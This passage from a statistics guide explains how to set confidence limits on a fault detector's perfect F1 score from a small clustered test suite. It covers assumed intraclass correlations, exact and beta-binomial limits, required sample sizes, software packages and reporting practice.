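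The count of 29 also depends on the convention for n_eff. Akhtar and colleagues set it to the square root of the number of test items so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. For the invented suite's 60 cases, this gives 7.7, which is not an effective sample size in the clustering sense. That would be 12 if all five runs of every task agreed. If Detector B had the best score and Detector A the fifth best, with accuracies of 1 and 0.917, the index would be 0.49 using the square root and 0.004 using all 60 cases. In the study's sensitivity check, switching from the square root to the full number left only 18.3% of benchmarks in the same saturation category, although their ranking changed little.

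### Detector B under stated assumptions

Since Detector B's results contain no information about the ICC, its report has to assume a value. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. Choose ρ and calculate the design effect, which is 1 + 4ρ for five runs per task.
2. Divide the 30 relevant cases by the design effect to get the effective number, v_e.
3. Calculate the Wilson lower limit for F1, which is v_e/(v_e + 1.92) after a perfect score.

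| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective relevant cases | 95% lower limit for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 0.940 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 15 | 0.886 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.839 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 7.5 | 0.796 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.758 |

These limits need no correction for a small number of clusters, because the evaluator assumes the ICC, ρ, instead of estimating it. The differences between the rows reflect the uncertainty about ρ.

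A report can present one row as its main result if it also gives the first and last rows. An ICC of 0.5 is reasonable for the main row because it lies within the range measured for agents' repeated answers and for repeated verdicts. Those measurements don't include a detector's errors on different runs of the same task, so 0.5 is still a convention. The evaluator should choose the ICC before scoring the detector, because it affects the confidence limit more than most choices of formula do.

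The evaluator can also avoid assuming an ICC by scoring whole tasks strictly. A faulty task then counts as a success only if the detector flags all five runs, and a clean task counts as a false alarm if the detector flags any run. When every task has the same number of runs, strict scoring cannot raise the true F1, so a lower limit for the strict score is also a lower limit for the ordinary one. Detector B has six successes out of six relevant tasks, which gives a Clopper-Pearson limit of 0.702. This limit holds for any correlation between runs, provided the tasks are independent. The Wilson limit of 0.758 is too high for only six tasks.

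Near-perfect scores are more likely to be misreported than perfect ones, because the usual ICC formula fails visibly after a perfect score but gives a plausible number, based on almost no information, after one miss. If Detector B had missed one of the 30 faults, the formula would give an ICC of zero, and software would calculate the interval as if the cases were independent. The lower limit for F1 would then be 0.909, compared with 0.807 under an assumed ρ of 0.5. The sensitivity table is therefore just as necessary for a detector with one or two errors as for one with none.

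### Why the same ICC can give different limits

The beta-binomial model is an alternative to the effective sample size. It assumes that each task has its own recall, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p, and that runs of a task are independent once its recall is fixed. The chance that the detector finds all m faults in a task is then the product, over j from 0 to m − 1, of:

(p(1 − ρ) + jρ) / ((1 − ρ) + jρ)

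For five runs per task and a ρ of 0.5, the chance of a perfect score on one task is p(p + 1)(p + 2)(p + 3)(p + 4)/120. The chance of a perfect score on all six tasks is the sixth power of that. Setting this equal to 0.025 and solving for p gives a lower limit for recall of 0.753, compared with 0.722 from the Wilson formula with 10 effective cases.

| Assumed ρ | Recall, adjusted Wilson | Recall, beta-binomial |
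|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.886 | 0.884 |
| 0.25 | 0.796 | 0.825 |
| 0.5 | 0.722 | 0.753 |
| 0.75 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.541 |

The Wilson formula uses a normal approximation, which raises its limit above the exact one, 0.692 for 10 independent cases. The beta-binomial calculation is exact, which alone would make its limit lower than Wilson's, but it treats clustering differently, and this raises its limit above Wilson's.

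The perfect score is stronger evidence than the design effect implies, equivalent to about 13 independent cases instead of 10. The design effect describes the variance of the number of hits, which gives extra weight to tasks with many misses because it depends on squared deviations. A design effect of 3 therefore corresponds to misses in groups of three. Under the beta-binomial model with a ρ of 0.5 and a recall close to 1, a task with any misses has only about 2.2 of them on average. For the same overall miss rate, smaller groups mean more groups, and so a lower chance of having no misses. At high values of ρ, the extra strength of the evidence shrinks, and the error of the normal approximation outweighs it.

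The beta distribution is an assumption. If the detector instead never misses a fault on most tasks but has the same high miss rate on all the rest, the exact lower limit for recall is 0.700 at the same ICC of 0.5, below both figures in the table. The ICC alone does not determine how likely a perfect score is, so a third decimal place means little here. A report could reasonably say that recall is at least about 0.7 if ρ is 0.5.

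### A separate limit for false alarms

F1 depends on the mix of faulty and clean cases, so readers with a different mix need recall and the false-alarm rate separately. Detector B raised no false alarms on 30 clean cases from six tasks. The Wilson upper limit for its false-alarm rate is 0.114 if the cases are independent, 0.278 if the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.5, and 0.390 if each task counts as one case. The exact limit, also counting each task as one case, is 0.459 and does not depend on ρ. Because ρ may differ between false alarms and misses, a report can use a different value for each.

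A reader can combine the lower limit for recall with the upper limit for false alarms to get a cautious F1 for any mix. The following table does this with the Wilson limits.

| Share of faulty cases | Independent cases | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.886 | 0.722 | 0.610 |
| 10% | 0.610 | 0.342 | 0.238 |
| 1% | 0.135 | 0.049 | 0.030 |

The first row is lower than the F1 limits given earlier because it combines the worst plausible recall with the worst plausible false-alarm rate. For a suite with the intended mix, the direct F1 limit is better. The other rows show that the suite provides little information about performance when faults are rare. If one case in 100 is faulty, an F1 of 0.9 requires a false-alarm rate of at most 0.22%, even with perfect recall. Supporting that rate with a Wilson limit would require about 1,700 independent clean cases with no false alarms.

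### How many cases a claim needs

Rearranging the formula for a perfect score gives the number of relevant cases needed for a Wilson lower limit of L:

v = 1.92 × L / (1 − L)

The table multiplies this number by the design effect for five runs per task. The numbers in brackets are faulty tasks.

| Lower limit for F1 | Independent cases | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 18 | 54 (11) | 90 (18) |
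| 0.95 | 37 | 111 (23) | 185 (37) |
| 0.99 | 191 | 573 (115) | 955 (191) |

The suite also needs clean tasks in the proportion that the F1 claim assumes, because without them the detector cannot raise a false alarm. If new tasks are easy to create, running each one once is the most efficient design. With one run each, 37 faulty tasks support the same claim as 23 faulty tasks with five runs each.

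All these numbers are for a perfect score, but a good detector may well make an error. A detector with a true F1 of 0.98 classifies 37 independent relevant cases without an error only 23% of the time. One error reduces the lower limit from 0.95 to 0.926, and reaching 0.95 with one error takes 56 relevant cases instead of 37. With 175 relevant cases, a detector can make up to nine errors and still have a lower limit of 0.95, and one with a true F1 of 0.98 stays within nine errors about 85% of the time. An evaluator who wants to demonstrate an F1 of 0.95 should plan for a suite with roughly 175 relevant cases.

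The evaluator should also fix the sample size in advance. *Don't Pass@k (2025)* recommends collecting more samples until a Bayesian interval reaches a chosen width. This can work for measuring performance on a fixed set of problems. But if the aim is to estimate performance on new tasks, repeated runs of the same twelve tasks could reach that width while adding little information about new ones.

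Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, approaches the same problem through the weight of evidence. After n independent cases without a failure, the odds of a high failure rate p_u against a lower one p_s change by a factor of:

((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))^n

If the cases are independent, Detector B's 30 hits reduce the odds of a 10% miss rate over a 5% miss rate to a fifth of their previous value. If only the six tasks count as independent, the hits multiply those odds by 0.72, so the perfect score barely favours the lower rate. Distinguishing smaller rates takes far more cases. Kaur calculates that it takes 458 trials without a failure to shift the odds between rates of 1% and 0.5% by a factor of ten.

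When new cases are too expensive, an evaluator can look for more information in existing ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation (2026)* tested this on models that had solved every available problem. A language model compared pairs of correct transcripts, and the comparisons predicted performance on harder problems with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The method was unreliable when new kinds of models appeared. For example, judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. For a detector, the corresponding information might be the numerical score behind each label, or how close each clean case came to triggering a rule. These margins can reveal weak tasks before any errors occur, but converting them into an error rate requires separate validation.

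### Competing methods and their software

The Wilson interval is the consistent recommendation for small samples when cases are independent. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares methods in simulations and recommends it for a single pass rate with 15 to 100 items. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items because they were too narrow in nearly every setting. The accompanying Python package, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The invented suite has twelve tasks, so it falls below that minimum if tasks are the items. The package also has a version of the Wilson interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves its validation to later work.

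Another Python package, evalci (Chandrahas, 2026), offers Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals for independent cases and a cluster bootstrap for cases that are not independent. Chandrahas checked the two binomial intervals against an established statistics library. The cluster bootstrap is useful for a suite with dozens of tasks and a fair number of errors, but for Detector B it gives an interval with no width.

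The R package ratesci implements the cluster-adjusted Wilson interval of Saha and colleagues. The function, in Laud's *R/clusterpci.R*, estimates the ICC from the hits in each cluster, which gives 0/0 for Detector B. It has no argument for an assumed ICC, but the Wilson routine it calls accepts a design effect, so an evaluator can supply one there or do the calculation by hand. By default the function also applies a skewness correction, listed in its documentation as still to be evaluated, and getting the ordinary Wilson interval requires switching it off.

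Hierarchical Bayesian models can produce an interval even when the detector made no errors, because prior distributions supply information that the data lack. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with nested data and fewer than 20 data points. The model estimates all groups together and pulls each group's estimate towards the others, which stabilizes estimates for groups with little data. It works on the logit scale, where a rate p becomes log(p/(1 − p)).

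The choice of prior matters a lot after a perfect score. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues give the overall logit a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under this prior, the chance that a detector's recall exceeds 0.95 is about one in 600. If the evaluator applied it to Detector B's 30 hits and assumed the same recall on every task, the 95% credible interval would run from about 0.81 to 0.98. The interval would exclude near-perfect recall even though the detector made no errors.

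The example's prior for variation between groups errs in the other direction. It is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1, which at a recall of 0.9 corresponds to an ICC of about 0.001. If the groups were tasks, the model would treat their runs as almost independent, and Detector B's data could not correct that assumption. Luettgau and colleagues chose these values for groups that were whole benchmarks, with more than a thousand answers each, where the data outweigh the priors. They recommend simulating from the priors before the analysis to check that the results are sensible, which for a detector suite means checking the implied recall and ICC. The Bayesian model of Bowyer and colleagues assumes much stronger clustering.

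Two of the framework's rules can mislead in small suites. The first is that deterministic output needs no statistics. This is right for a fixed rule's score on traces already collected, but not for a claim about new tasks. The second is that two systems are equivalent when one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A small test produces a wide interval that can easily contain a narrower one, even if the systems differ considerably.

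A hierarchical model is most useful when other results are available. If ten detectors have labelled the same tasks and most of them made errors, the model can estimate how strongly errors cluster and apply that estimate to a detector that made none. This assumes that the detector's errors would cluster as strongly as the others' do.

The NIST report by Keller and colleagues also favours explicit models, specifically generalized linear mixed models, which separate variance due to the choice of questions from variance between runs. According to Arawjo, the report warns that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method. A perfect score is an extreme case, because a maximum-likelihood fit of such a model gives no finite estimate of the logit. A separate NIST draft, AI 800-2, sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. Princeton University's *Comment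 on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes analysis and reporting as the last of the draft's three stages.

The following table shows what each approach gives for Detector B.

| Method | Result for Detector B | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson with assumed ICC | F1 at least 0.839 at ρ = 0.5 | Few or no errors, with a range of ICCs |
| Exact limit by task | F1 at least 0.702 | No errors and no basis for an ICC |
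| Beta-binomial | Recall at least 0.753 at ρ = 0.5 | No errors, as a check on the Wilson limit |
| Cluster bootstrap | 1 to 1 | Dozens of tasks and a fair number of errors |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | Depends on the priors | Related results or defensible priors |

For a single detector with a perfect score, the adjusted Wilson limit is convenient because a reader can recalculate it for a different ICC in one line. The exact limit by task is the safest choice when a decision depends on the result.

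### What to include in the report

Bean and colleagues ask benchmark authors to report the sample size, justify its statistical power and give uncertainty estimates for all main scores. A detector's report needs more detail, because the score alone does not reveal the number of relevant cases or how they cluster. It should contain:

- the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, for the suite and for each task
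- the number of tasks, the runs of each, and the level at which the evaluator clustered the cases
- whether the interval applies to new runs of the same tasks or to new tasks
- the interval method and confidence level
- the ICC, whether the evaluator assumed or estimated it, and the limits for other values
- the share of faulty cases, and the F1 of a detector that flags everything
- how the evaluator obtained the labels and planted any faults
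- whether anyone chose the detector's thresholds, rules or prompts using the same suite, and how many versions they tried

For Detector B, most of this fits into a short paragraph:

> Detector B made no errors on 60 cases (30 true positives and 30 true negatives). The suite has six tasks with a planted fault and six clean tasks, each run five times. F1 is 1, with a 95% Wilson lower limit of 0.84 for new tasks of the same kind and mix, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between runs of a task. The limit is 0.94 if runs are independent and 0.76 if all runs of a task agree. The corresponding upper limits for the false-alarm rate are 0.28, 0.11 and 0.39. Flagging every case would give an F1 of 0.67. The evaluator fixed the detector's threshold before scoring it on this suite.

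Benchmark developers can also say in advance what they will do when detectors stop making errors. Akhtar and colleagues recommend criteria for revising or retiring a benchmark, along with larger test sets, harder items and regular updates. Keeping a suite private may not be enough to keep it informative. Their study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of its 60 benchmarks were private.

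### What an interval cannot repair

Kaur lists three conditions for using test results to draw conclusions about real use: enough data, test inputs that represent real ones, and success that reflects a general ability instead of familiarity with the test. A confidence interval addresses only the first condition, the amount of data.

Planted faults that are too easy fail the second condition. Kaur shows that the value of a clean result depends on how much more often an unsafe system would fail the test than a safe one. The same reasoning applies to detectors. If a poor detector would find 10% of the planted faults and a good one 90%, a single hit multiplies the odds that the detector is the good one by nine. If both would find nearly every planted fault, hundreds of hits may provide almost no evidence. Running a deliberately weak detector on the suite can reveal this problem. If simple keyword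 matching also gets a perfect score, the suite is too easy to show that a better detector is worth using.

Wrong labels can also make a perfect score misleading. If three of the 30 supposedly clean cases contain real faults, Detector B missed all three, and its true F1 on the suite is 0.952 instead of 1. A good detector would usually disagree with random labelling mistakes, but it won't disagree with mistakes it shares, which are likely when the labels come from a similar language model. For scores from a language-model judge, Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels on a random subset of cases to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it. The evalstats package requires at least 15 human labels and 50 judged items for this method. A suite of 60 cases only just qualifies, and it is small enough for people to check every label.

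Tuning a detector on the suite makes the interval unreliable because the best of several attempts is partly lucky. A detector with a true recall of 0.9 finds 30 out of 30 independent faults 4% of the time. If an evaluator tries ten versions with that recall and their errors are independent, at least one will get a perfect score 35% of the time. Real versions of a detector tend to share errors, which reduces the effect, but the evaluator cannot tell by how much from the winning score. Scoring the final version once, on tasks that played no part in its development, avoids this problem. Holding out some runs of the same tasks is not enough because a threshold tuned on four runs of a task may fit the fifth just as well.
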